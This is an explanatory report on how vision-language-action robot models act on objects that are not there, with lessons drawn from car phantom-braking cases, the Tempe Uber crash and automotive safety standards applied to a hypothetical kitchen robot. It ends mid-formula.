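# Robots that act on objects that are not there: how vision-language-action models fail and how to verify them

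## What it means for a robot to act on an object that is not there

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs a robot's motion. For example, given a picture of a table and the instruction "put the salad dressing in the basket", it starts to move the robot's arm. Google introduced the term in July 2023 with its RT-2 model, and much of the robotics industry has since built on the same design. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry and runs an espresso machine with no extra training for either job.

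Robots running these models also sometimes reach for a bottle that isn't on the table, or move an empty gripper across the kitchen and open it over the basket. An *absent-object action* is motion directed at an object that is not in the scene, or not where the motion requires it to be. Anyone deciding whether such a robot may run near people first needs to know how it produces its motion, because the design allows this error to arise in several ways.

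### From picture to motion

RT-2 is the easiest model to follow. Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes how it works in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Google sent the model one camera image and a request, such as to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. The model returned a string of numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Three of these set the gripper's target position, three set its rotation, and one set how far it should open. The robot moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the cycle repeated, perhaps dozens of times per task. One attempt at a task, from the first action to the last, is called a *rollout*.

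Later models keep this loop, and nearly all of them have three parts. A vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process much as it processes words. A language backbone combines these tokens with the instruction. An action output then turns the result into commands for the joints or the gripper. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) calls this arrangement universal among modern VLAs. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, gives 2 to 7 billion parameters as typical for the backbones of open models, while *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes one with 552 billion. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's newest model as the company's most capable VLA.

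The action output comes in two main forms. The older one divides each dimension of movement into 256 steps, and the backbone predicts step numbers the way it would predict words. RT-2 works this way, as does OpenVLA, an open model used in many experiments. The method needs no change to the language model, but the motion cannot be finer than one step, and long motions take many predictions.

Most current general-purpose models instead attach a smaller network, the action expert, which produces continuous values by a method called flow matching. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, set the pattern. Their action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them repeatedly until they form a usable motion:

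$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Here $A$ is the motion being generated, $o$ is the observation (images, instruction and joint angles), and $v_\theta$ is the correction the network has learned to make. The variable $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished motion). With $\delta = 0.1$, the process takes ten steps.

Both forms produce motion commands, and neither has a specific output for "there is no salad dressing here". A model with no other output could express that only by commanding the arm to stay where it is. Some models produce text before they act, which could include a refusal, but only if the training or the surrounding software uses the text for that purpose.

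A robot can also act on an object that is no longer there because it moves between camera images. Current models predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of commands, because this makes motion smoother and spreads the computation over several commands. π0 predicts 50 commands at a time. Black and colleagues ran the first 25 on robots that take 50 commands a second, and the first 16 on robots that take 20, before the model processed another image. For those 0.5 or 0.8 seconds, new camera images could not change the arm's motion. The newer π0.7 also predicts 50 commands and carries out 15 or 25 of them. If a person lifts the bottle away just after the camera takes an image, the arm keeps heading for the old spot until the next chunk arrives. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres in half a second.

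Most VLAs also receive only the current frame, according to *Physical AI*, even though the arm often hides the target. Such a policy cannot check earlier frames when it has to continue a task whose last step may have failed. π0.7 is an exception because it receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken one second apart.

Many systems add a *planner*, a vision-language model that breaks a broad instruction into steps. A separate *policy* carries out the steps by mapping what the robot currently observes to motion commands. Google's PaLM-E worked this way a few months before RT-2. It ran in a data centre and produced sentences like "move the blue block to the left", which a smaller model on the robot translated into movement. In π0.7, a request to clean the kitchen becomes steps such as "open the fridge door". With this division, the policy can receive a false instruction that no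 human gave, because a person may make a reasonable request and the planner may then name an object that the kitchen does not contain.

### Four cases

Most of the experiments on this error run in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows language instructions to carry out 130 tasks. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) groups the tasks into four suites, provides 50 human demonstrations for each task, and counts a task as done once conditions such as "the bottle is in the basket" hold in the simulator. In *LIBERO-PRO*, which extends the benchmark with larger changes to the scenes, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can score above 90% on the original by replaying memorised motions, because its test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts of the objects.

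**The named object is missing.** Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from a scene but kept the instruction to pick it up. The arm reached for the place where the bottle normally stands and closed its gripper on nothing. They infer that the policy does not check visually whether an object exists before it starts to reach. A success score would have hidden this behaviour, because no rollout can succeed without the bottle, so an arm that stays still and an arm that reaches both get zero. An instruction that presupposes something the scene does not contain is a *false-premise instruction*. The right response is *abstention*, which means withholding motion and either saying so or asking for clarification. Abstaining from an instruction that the robot could have carried out is a *false refusal*.

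**The arm goes to where the object stood in training.** Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the positions of the requested object and another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs they tested went almost exclusively to the place where the requested object had stood in the training demonstrations, and the sixth usually did. In one example, the butter stood in its new position from the start of the rollout, but the arm went to where it had stood in the demonstrations. In a real home, the object may never have been in the place the arm reaches for.

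**The robot carries on as if it held something.** The gripper closes too early, short of the object, then the arm moves to the basket and the empty gripper opens over it. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this *state hallucination*: the policy continues a task as though a robot-object state, such as a firm grip, had been reached when it had not. It can occur at three stages. In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes in free space without touching the target. In a transport hallucination, the closed gripper moves towards the destination without the object, and in a place hallucination it opens there with nothing to release. A grasp that touches the object but slips does not count, because that is ordinary clumsiness, but carrying on to the basket afterwards does. Unlike the missing salad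 dressing, the object may be in full view throughout and absent only from the gripper.

**The robot reacts to a phantom obstacle.** It changes course or refuses to move because of an obstacle that does not exist. *CapNav* (2026), a benchmark for indoor navigation, asked vision-language models about routes through three-dimensional scenes and found invented obstacles, such as closed doors, in 418 of 1,500 sampled answers. No robot moved in that part of the study, so it is evidence of the errors a planner might pass on and only indirect evidence of how robots behave. A robot with such a planner could turn back at an open doorway. Stopping for a phantom obstacle seems less dangerous than swerving around one, since an arm that swerves while holding a full pan moves into space where somebody may be standing.

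### Errors that resemble it

The term *object hallucination* comes from image captioning, where a model might write "a dog on a sofa" under a photograph of an empty sofa. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) describes a system in which such an error can make a robot move. A vision-language model describes what the camera on a four-legged robot shows and names target objects. A detector then searches the image for each name, and the resulting position becomes a waypoint on the robot's map. The objects that the model invented included a spoon, a dining table and a dog. An invented dog in the description is a captioning error, but it becomes an absent-object action if the detector matches the name to some patch of the image and the robot sets off towards it.

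Grasping the wrong object is harder to distinguish from acting on an absent one. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. A check only for whether some object stood at the target would have passed this attempt. Yet the arm's path stayed nearly the same whether they replaced the bottle, moved it or removed it. Whether an observer records "grasped air" or "grasped the wrong item" can therefore depend on what happens to be at the end of the path. It still makes sense to count the two outcomes separately, because they lead to different harm and call for different safeguards.

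A third related concept, action hallucination, has a confusingly similar name. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the term for motion that is physically impossible or breaks a constraint of the environment, such as passing through a solid obstacle or exceeding a joint's limits. They define a function $f_{\text{phys}}(s,a)$ that equals 1 if action $a$ from state $s$ respects those constraints and 0 if it is an action hallucination. Their main results assume a policy with perfect information about the scene, which rules out poor perception as a cause. They trace the failures to three structural barriers in how the models generate motion.

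Under Soh and Lim's definition of valid action, the reach for the missing salad dressing scores 1 because the arm moves through free air and stays within its limits, so the definition doesn't rule out reaching for absent objects. Their wider category, plan hallucination, covers any sequence of actions that fails to reach the goal, but they restrict the analysis to tasks that some sequence of actions could solve. No sequence can put an absent bottle into a basket, so this case falls outside the analysis.

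### How a false motion differs from a false sentence

*HEAL* (2025), a study of language-model planners, calls hallucination in robots qualitatively different from hallucination in conversation. Its examples are a robot that places sharp utensils in an empty cabinet and one that tries to press buttons on a bare wall. A robot's hallucination can cause physical damage. It can also affect later actions, because the robot repeatedly looks and moves, and each action changes the scene from which the next one starts.

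Suppose a robot is told to fetch the mug beside the kettle, and there is no mug. If a chatbot wrongly reports a mug, the reader can check the claim and discard it. A robot arm that reaches for the mug may knock over a glass. The policy then computes its next chunk of actions from an image of a tipped glass and a wet counter, which may resemble nothing in the training demonstrations. If the gripper has closed on air, the arm may go on to carry nothing towards the person who asked. Lee and colleagues note that the mismatch can persist through later actions, so that one local mistake affects several stages of a task.

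False sentences can build on each other too, since a language model continues from its own text. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of software and robot agents, describes the accumulation of errors across modules as a general feature of agents and physical danger as one possible result. But a robot cannot undo breaking a glass, whereas deleting false text restores the earlier situation.

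The loop also gives the policy a chance to correct the error with each new image, because a clear view of an empty gripper is evidence that the grasp has failed. In state hallucination, the policy receives this evidence but does not change its next commands.

### An invented kitchen robot

Rates from experiments are hard to picture, so the rest of this report uses an invented robot as an example. It has one arm, works at a kitchen counter with people within reach, and receives 1,000 commands a day. Of these, 20 name something that is absent, perhaps because the milk is finished or somebody has taken the scissors upstairs. Neither number comes from a survey of real kitchens.

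If the robot acts on every false-premise instruction, it makes 20 false reaches a day, or about 7,300 a year. The other 980 commands are sound, and wrongly refusing 1% of them would annoy its owners about ten times a day. The 20 false-premise commands include only those that refer to a missing object. A sound command can also fail because the butter is on the wrong shelf, the gripper closed too early, or the robot detected an obstacle that wasn't there.

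## What accident and defect records show about phantom objects

Phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard on an empty road, resembles the robot that turns back at an open doorway. Regulators have collected drivers' reports of it for years. The reports come from machines in ordinary use with people nearby, so they should help show how often a phantom obstacle hurts someone. But while a driver can report that the road looked clear, they usually can't know what the car's software had detected.

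### Tesla's unexpected braking

In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022, case PE22-002), lists 354 complaints over nine months and no crashes or injuries. The investigation covers an estimated 416,000 cars. Owners described sudden braking at highway speeds, without warning and often several times in one drive.

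NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, by which time it covered 695,000 cars. Its closing notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), reports 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla, or about 25,900 in total without duplicates. Tesla had therefore received about 22 times as many complaints as the agency. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists the reference numbers of the 1,182 complaints to the agency, so anyone can look up what the owners wrote.

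Cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds while adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driving systems was on. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA found no collisions.

The agency closed the case mainly for these reasons, which in its view showed "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It also cited the fall in reports to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce the braking. But the agency warns at the end of the notice that closing the case is not a finding that the cars have no safety-related defect, and that it may act again. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected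 braking* (2026), a short summary of the decision, omits that warning.

Reports could have fallen even if the cars still brake for nothing as often as before. NHTSA observed that complaints coincided with a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so the count partly measures how many owners had heard of the problem. Some owners may also have got used to the braking or stopped using the feature. The starting figure is uncertain too, because the closing notice gives 314 complaints at the opening of the investigation instead of 354 and does not explain the difference.

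The lack of crashes is stronger evidence. If the 25,900 reports describe separate, independent events and owners would have reported any crash, the true crash rate is below about one in 8,600 events, with 95% confidence (a common approximation for zero crashes is 3 divided by the number of events). Both assumptions are generous. The figure also applies only to cars with a driver who can press the accelerator, and a person standing beside the kitchen robot has no equivalent control.

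The investigation did not establish what the cars had reacted to. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Before the switch, radar readings may have contradicted the cameras when they misread a shadow, but the notice does not include this explanation.

### Rear-end collisions in Europe

Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of ‘phantom breaking’* describes a 2020 Peugeot 208 that suddenly braked at about 120 km/h on France's A40 motorway in April 2025, although its driver saw no obstacle. The braking led to a rear-end collision. The suspected cause is automatic emergency braking, which has been compulsory in all new EU cars since July 2024. NHTSA treats the Tesla problem as separate from emergency braking. This difference may explain why the Tesla file contains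 no collisions, since an emergency system can brake at full force, which leaves the following driver much less time to react.

In The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*, the driver of the Peugeot says that nobody examined the car, because the prosecutor's office declined a police request for a technical appraisal on the grounds that there had been no deaths. The other driver's insurer paid. The collision was real, but only the driver's account supports the claim that the road was empty. According to a written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, manufacturers usually lock a car's data behind proprietary tools, so an owner cannot prove a malfunction without the manufacturer's consent or a lawsuit.

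The driver's appeal for similar stories drew over 600 replies. A Norwegian survey, *Phantom braking in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2021), suggests that the experience is common. Of the nearly 25,000 people sent the questionnaire, 3,415 drivers answered, and over 70% of them had experienced phantom braking at least once. Drivers who had experienced it were probably more likely to answer. They most often connected it with the shape of the road, oncoming traffic, or structures beside and above the road. Most respondents remained positive about driver assistance and kept it switched on, which suggests that the braking had not often frightened them badly.

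The name also covers several different errors. Brussels Signal reports that shadows, road markings, overhead signs and dirty windscreens can produce a false obstacle. It also describes cars that brake on the motorway because of a 70 km/h sign meant for drivers taking an exit. These cars read a real sign correctly but apply it to the wrong road. Checking that an object is there might prevent braking for a shadow, but it would not prevent braking for the exit sign.

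The French inquiry was still open in summer 2026. According to J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"*, the SSMVM, the state service that monitors vehicles on the market, began technical investigations in August 2025 into software faults, badly calibrated sensors and weather that disturbs the sensors' signals. The transport ministry added a public questionnaire that October. At the end of June 2026, Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* (2026) reported a group action before the court in Aix-en-Provence, with eleven complainants according to Topalidou's *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (2026). Manufacturers dispute that there is a widespread defect, according to The Connexion's *French driving updates* (2026). On 1 September, a drivers' lobby was still complaining about the government's slow response, according to Breizh-Info's *Freinages fantômes* (2026). Belgium's road safety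 institute has started its own investigation.

A motorway collision that killed seven people in Romania in January 2026 shows why an early suspicion should not count as a cause. Driver-assistance systems were suspected at first, but investigators later found that the car did not use lane assist and that its driver was under the influence of alcohol, cocaine and cannabis.

### The Tempe crash

A machine can also fail to act on something that is there, and designers who try to prevent phantom braking can make this more likely. On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

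| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
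| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. In that respect the crash fits ISO 21448, the standard for hazards from systems that work as built but perceive or decide wrongly.

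Uber called the one-second delay *action suppression*. It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The car withheld braking for that second while the software verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. The operator received no alert when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the system would perceive a nonexistent hazard and make an extreme manoeuvre.

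A separate rule would have kept the car from braking hard before the fatal crash even without this one-second delay. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system was not allowed to use it just to reduce the impact. It could only sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

A rough calculation from the speeds in NTSB's timeline shows what was at stake. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s (43 mph), about 22 metres from the point of impact. Had it immediately braked at a constant 7 m/s², its speed on impact would have been

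$$v = \sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 18 mph, instead of the actual 39 mph. However, Uber's limit of 5 m/s³ on how fast the braking could build up would have prevented most of that reduction. With braking that grew at that rate from zero, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. By the time the emergency logic began, the software had already lost more than four seconds by misjudging where she was going.

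The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

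### What fewer false alarms cost

A simple model shows why Uber's concern was reasonable and where its solution went wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the obstacle is real, $C_F$ the harm from braking for nothing, and $C_M$ the harm from failing to brake for something real. Braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, and not braking has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Braking is therefore the better choice when

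$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If hitting a person is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake when the probability that the obstacle is real exceeds 1%. With a threshold this low, most emergency stops could be false alarms. The threshold rises if a lorry is close behind, because a needless stop is then more dangerous. Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. That count does not show how many followed needless braking.

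Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but the machine keeps moving while it waits. At 43 mph, a vehicle travels 19 metres in one second. The kitchen robot's arm, at half a metre per second, would travel 50 centimetres in that time, enough to reach somebody standing at the counter.

When a delay occurs matters as much as how long it lasts. A delay before the arm starts to reach for the scissors only makes the owner wait, but a delay before a moving arm stops for a hand lets the arm get closer to the hand. A designer can therefore require strong evidence before the arm starts moving and let weak evidence stop it, except when a sudden stop may itself be dangerous, such as when the robot is holding a full pan. A car on a motorway has fewer safe options, since it is already moving when the doubt arises and stopping may cause a collision.

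After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the delay, testing the effect as it went, and finally removed it. It also allowed the car to brake hard when braking could only reduce an impact, not prevent it. According to the NTSB, Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. If that is right, the delay was preventing little unnecessary braking by the time Uber removed it. But Uber had also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Better tracking may have removed some false alarms that the delay once suppressed, and Uber's figures do not separate the effects of the two changes.

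Production cars still fail to detect some pedestrians. *Neue Notbremsassistenten übersehen Kinder in Warnkleidung* (Wietlisbach, October 2026) reports that the German motoring club ADAC tested six cars and found weaknesses in how their emergency braking detected pedestrians, especially children. A manufacturer that responded to the French complaints only by making its emergency braking less sensitive could make this problem worse. A test programme therefore needs both tests with real obstacles and false-activation tests, in which the car should not brake.

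### Deaths and injuries involving robots

In the best-known case of a robot supposedly mistaking a person for an object, the evidence for the mistake is much weaker than the headlines suggest. On 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, crushed a worker from a robotics company who had come to check its sensor. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* stated the mistake as fact. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) reported only that the machine "appears to have malfunctioned" and identified the man as a box, according to a news agency that cited the police.

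A day later the police gave a different account. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police station says the robot only picks up boxes and puts them on pallets, and has no advanced artificial intelligence. A second official, who was not authorised to speak to reporters, said security footage showed the man near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the machine. The official denied that the robot had confused a human with a box. Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* adds that early evidence pointed more to human error than to the machine, although police were still checking it for defects.

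If the second account is right, the sensor detected a real box and the robot treated it like every other box, so an existence check would have passed. The danger was that the robot could still move with a person within its reach. Protecting the man required a robot that could not move with someone so close, whatever its sensor detected. But the second account was also preliminary, and the official cited only security camera video, which can show a man with a box but not the signal that started the arm.

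A more recent injury also involved a machine that should have been unable to move. In January 2025 an industrial robotic arm in Queensland, Australia, reactivated, knocked a worker over and pressed down on them, breaking three ribs. The Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor's summary of the case records a failure of isolation, the practice of cutting off a machine's energy supply so that it cannot restart while somebody is near it. That finding does not depend on what the robot perceived. The food packaging manufacturer prosecuted over the injury pleaded guilty and was sentenced in July 2026.

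None of these cases traces an injury to a VLA. They are too few to show that no VLA has injured anyone, and a VLA's part in an accident could easily go unnoticed. The Queensland summary's phrase "an industrial robotic arm reactivated" could describe an arm running any control software, from a fixed program to a neural network.

Incident forms can have the same gap. The French questionnaire, SSMVM's *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, asks whether the car hit another vehicle or a fixed obstacle, whether anyone was injured or killed, and whether an expert has examined the car. A driver can answer these questions without knowing what the sensors detected. The form also asks whether the owner would let the authority examine the car, and an examination could eventually identify a cause. In December 2025 the French deputy Vincent Rolland (2025) asked whether the road safety authority planned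 an annual public report on incidents with driver-assistance systems.

An injury register would miss almost all of the hypothetical kitchen robot's 7,300 false reaches a year, because they would usually end with an empty gripper and no injury. To investigate them, someone would need the camera images, instruction, motion commands and gripper readings, all with synchronized timestamps, and a later check of what was actually on the counter. They would also need the total number of commands, because 50 false reaches in 1,000 commands is a much higher failure rate than 50 in a million.

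Even with a complete log, a VLA's failure would be harder to explain than the Tempe crash. Uber's software recorded a label for the woman at every stage, so the NTSB could see when the label changed from vehicle to bicycle. A VLA may not produce such labels. Its log could show the arm moving toward an empty patch of counter without showing whether the model had mistaken a shadow for the scissors or repeated a movement from training.

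## Listing the hazards with the methods of automotive safety

Uber's car reported no fault before the crash in Tempe. A robot arm that reaches for a missing bottle may also have no fault to report, because its motors, cameras and software are working as designed. Carmakers faced this problem before robot makers did and have a standard procedure for it.

### Hazards from a machine that isn't broken

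The older automotive standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor cable or a software bug. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains how engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and is the probability of being in a situation where the event could do harm. Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Together the ratings give a level from A to D, and a higher level means stricter requirements. The mildest combinations are labeled QM, for quality management, and have no special safety requirements.

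These ratings rest on the assumption that the function is safe as long as it works as designed. The next edition will probably keep that limit. Its draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October. The draft's scope excludes the "nominal performance" of these systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken. It therefore doesn't cover a working camera system that mistakes a shadow for a lorry.

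ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) fills this gap. It defines the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*. These are either insufficiencies of specification, where the description of what the system should do is incomplete, or performance insufficiencies, which are technical limits such as a sensor's short range.

Suppose someone tells the kitchen robot to pour tea into a mug, but the mug is in the dishwasher. If nobody specified that the robot must stop when the mug is missing, the specification is insufficient. If the specification covers this case but the robot mistakes a mug printed on a tea towel for a real one, its performance is insufficient. These two problems are hard to separate in a VLA because the model learns its task from demonstrations. If the mug is present in every demonstration, the training data omit the case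 of the missing mug, just as an incomplete specification would.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm show how the two standards can treat the same error differently. Their example is a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. The software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, so the car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. Under ISO 26262, they rate the event S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM, and class it as not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for checking the road. ISO 21448 requires a further assessment of the remaining risk because the severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. Someone making toast beside the kitchen robot isn't supervising it, so this reason for dismissing the hazard is weaker for the robot than for the car.

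### From function to triggering condition

The ISO 21448 procedure starts with a description of the function and its *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the system is designed to work. For the kitchen robot, the function might be fetching, pouring and wiping, and the domain might be one counter, in daylight or under the ceiling lamp, with people within reach.

Next, the engineers look for hazardous behaviour without yet asking about causes. Many use a short list of prompts. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) suggest omission, commission (such as emergency braking with no obstacle ahead) and incorrect action. A pouring robot could leave the mug empty (omission), pour without a mug (commission) or pour beside the mug (incorrect action). Another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also covers commands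 that come at the wrong time or last too long, as *Physical AI* explains. For example, a robot might keep pouring into a full mug.

Hazardous behaviour does not always cause harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) follows the machinery standard ISO 12100, in which a hazard becomes a hazardous situation when a person is exposed to it, and harm may follow. Boiling water spilled on a counter makes a mess if the kitchen is empty, but it can seriously burn a child whose hand is on the counter.

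The engineers then search for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances in a scene that set off the behaviour. In ISO's example, emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is the triggering condition, and the inaccurate perception is the insufficiency. The distinction matters because a carmaker can improve the perception but cannot take down the road signs, just as a robot maker cannot stop people from putting mugs in the dishwasher.

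A manufacturer can't deal with false-premise instructions just by adding a line to the manual. People ordinarily ask for a mug without checking that it's there, and ISO 21448 covers even reasonably foreseeable misuse. The standard excludes deliberate abuse and cyberattacks.

If the system's response to a triggering condition is unacceptable, the engineers change the function and repeat the assessment. They might improve the system, restrict what it may do, or have it hand control to a person. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, describes this cycle of changes and reassessment.

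### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The mug in its usual place, which the robot has handled successfully in tests, is known and not hazardous. The missing mug is known and hazardous until the maker deals with it. The printed tea towel is unknown and hazardous until somebody thinks of it or a robot pours onto one. The fourth area contains unknown scenarios that are not hazardous.

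*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes identifying a hazard as moving it from unknown to known, and mitigating it as moving it from unsafe to safe. The aim is to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous areas. Engineers test known scenarios directly, but they can find unknown ones only by exploring, for instance through long trials in varied homes, and by monitoring the system after release.

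### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI components. It guides developers in building an *assurance argument* for their own project, a reasoned case with evidence that the AI component is safe enough for its role. It sets no detailed requirements for the product because AI is changing quickly and its uses vary widely, and it leaves hazard analysis to the other two standards.

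In the kitchen, the work might start with the requirement that the robot tilt the kettle only when a mug is under the spout. The developers define which inputs to cover, such as glass mugs, dim light and steam. They link the requirement to the data, which must include counters without a mug. They test the model alone and as part of the robot, and they monitor it after release. If they retrain the model, someone must approve it again before it returns to use.

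Abbaspour and colleagues work through such a derivation for the hands-off car. One resulting requirement is that, at least five times a second, the software must compute its confidence that the car is on a permitted road. If the value falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and begin to slow the car within 100 milliseconds. They present these figures as a proof of concept. The same rule would be hard to apply to a VLA, which produces no such confidence value unless its developers add one.

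As of December 2026, these editions of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are still the latest published. The revision of ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), reached the working-draft stage in July and still covers only road vehicles. In October, ISO registered a new series, ISO 8800. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is meant to contain the general requirements, and later parts are meant to refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. A robot maker can use the automotive method but cannot claim conformity with standards written for cars. Robots have their own standards, and according to *Physical AI*, the requirements for a kitchen robot depend on its intended use and the hazards identified, so its maker needs a hazard list in any case.

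### The kitchen robot's hazards

The table applies the procedure to the four cases of false action, with a mild and a serious example of each. The severity classes come from ISO 26262, and the ratings are rough estimates of the worst likely injury.

| Case | Triggering condition | Resulting motion | Who or what is harmed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named object missing | The scissors are upstairs | The gripper closes on air | Nobody | S0 |
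| Named object missing | The mug is in the dishwasher | The arm pours boiling water onto the counter | A person at the counter, by scalding | S2 |
| Object not where it stood in training | The butter is on the left, and the right side is clear | The arm reaches to the right and finds nothing | Nobody | S0 |
| Object not where it stood in training | The butter is on the left, and a person is chopping onions on the right | The arm sweeps into the person's forearm | The person, by a bruise or cut | S1, or S2 if the knife slips badly |
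| State hallucination | Glare hides the edge of a sponge, and the gripper closes short of it | The empty gripper opens over the sink | Nobody | S0 |
| State hallucination | Glare hides the edge of the hob's knob, and the gripper closes short of it | The gripper turns in the air and withdraws, leaving the gas on | Everyone in the home, by fire | S3 |
| Phantom obstacle | A reflection looks like an object in the way | The arm stops before it has picked anything up | Nobody | S0 |
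| Phantom obstacle | Steam looks like an object in the way of a full pan | The arm swerves and spills hot soup | A person beside the robot, by scalding | S2 |

The rows in each pair involve the same kind of error, and its severity depends mostly on what the arm is holding, who is nearby and what the task was meant to achieve. *HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark for VLAs, applies this by pairing safe and unsafe scenarios that need nearly the same movements, such as inserting an object into a power outlet, and differ only in the meaning of the objects involved. It also marks the moment of *commitment*, when the robot enters a nearly irreversible configuration. Closing a gripper on air is usually not a commitment, because the gripper can open again, whereas pouring water from the kettle can't be undone.

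In the butter case, the arm may hit somebody on its way to the grasp point, so a check just before the gripper closes would come too late. In the gas case, the motion is harmless, and the danger comes from what the robot has failed to do. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends checking safety throughout a task and again at the end, and a final check of the flame would catch this error.

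The severity classes count only injuries, so a smashed wine bottle gets S0 if nobody steps on the glass. A household would still care about the bottle, so a robot maker might use a second scale for property damage. *Physical AI* also includes observable signals in a hazard record. For the hob, these signals would be a visible flame and a gripper closed further than the knob's width allows.

Severity doesn't tell the maker which row to tackle first. A rough estimate of the expected number of injuries combines three factors:

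$$R = \sum_i \lambda_i\, p_i\, q_i$$

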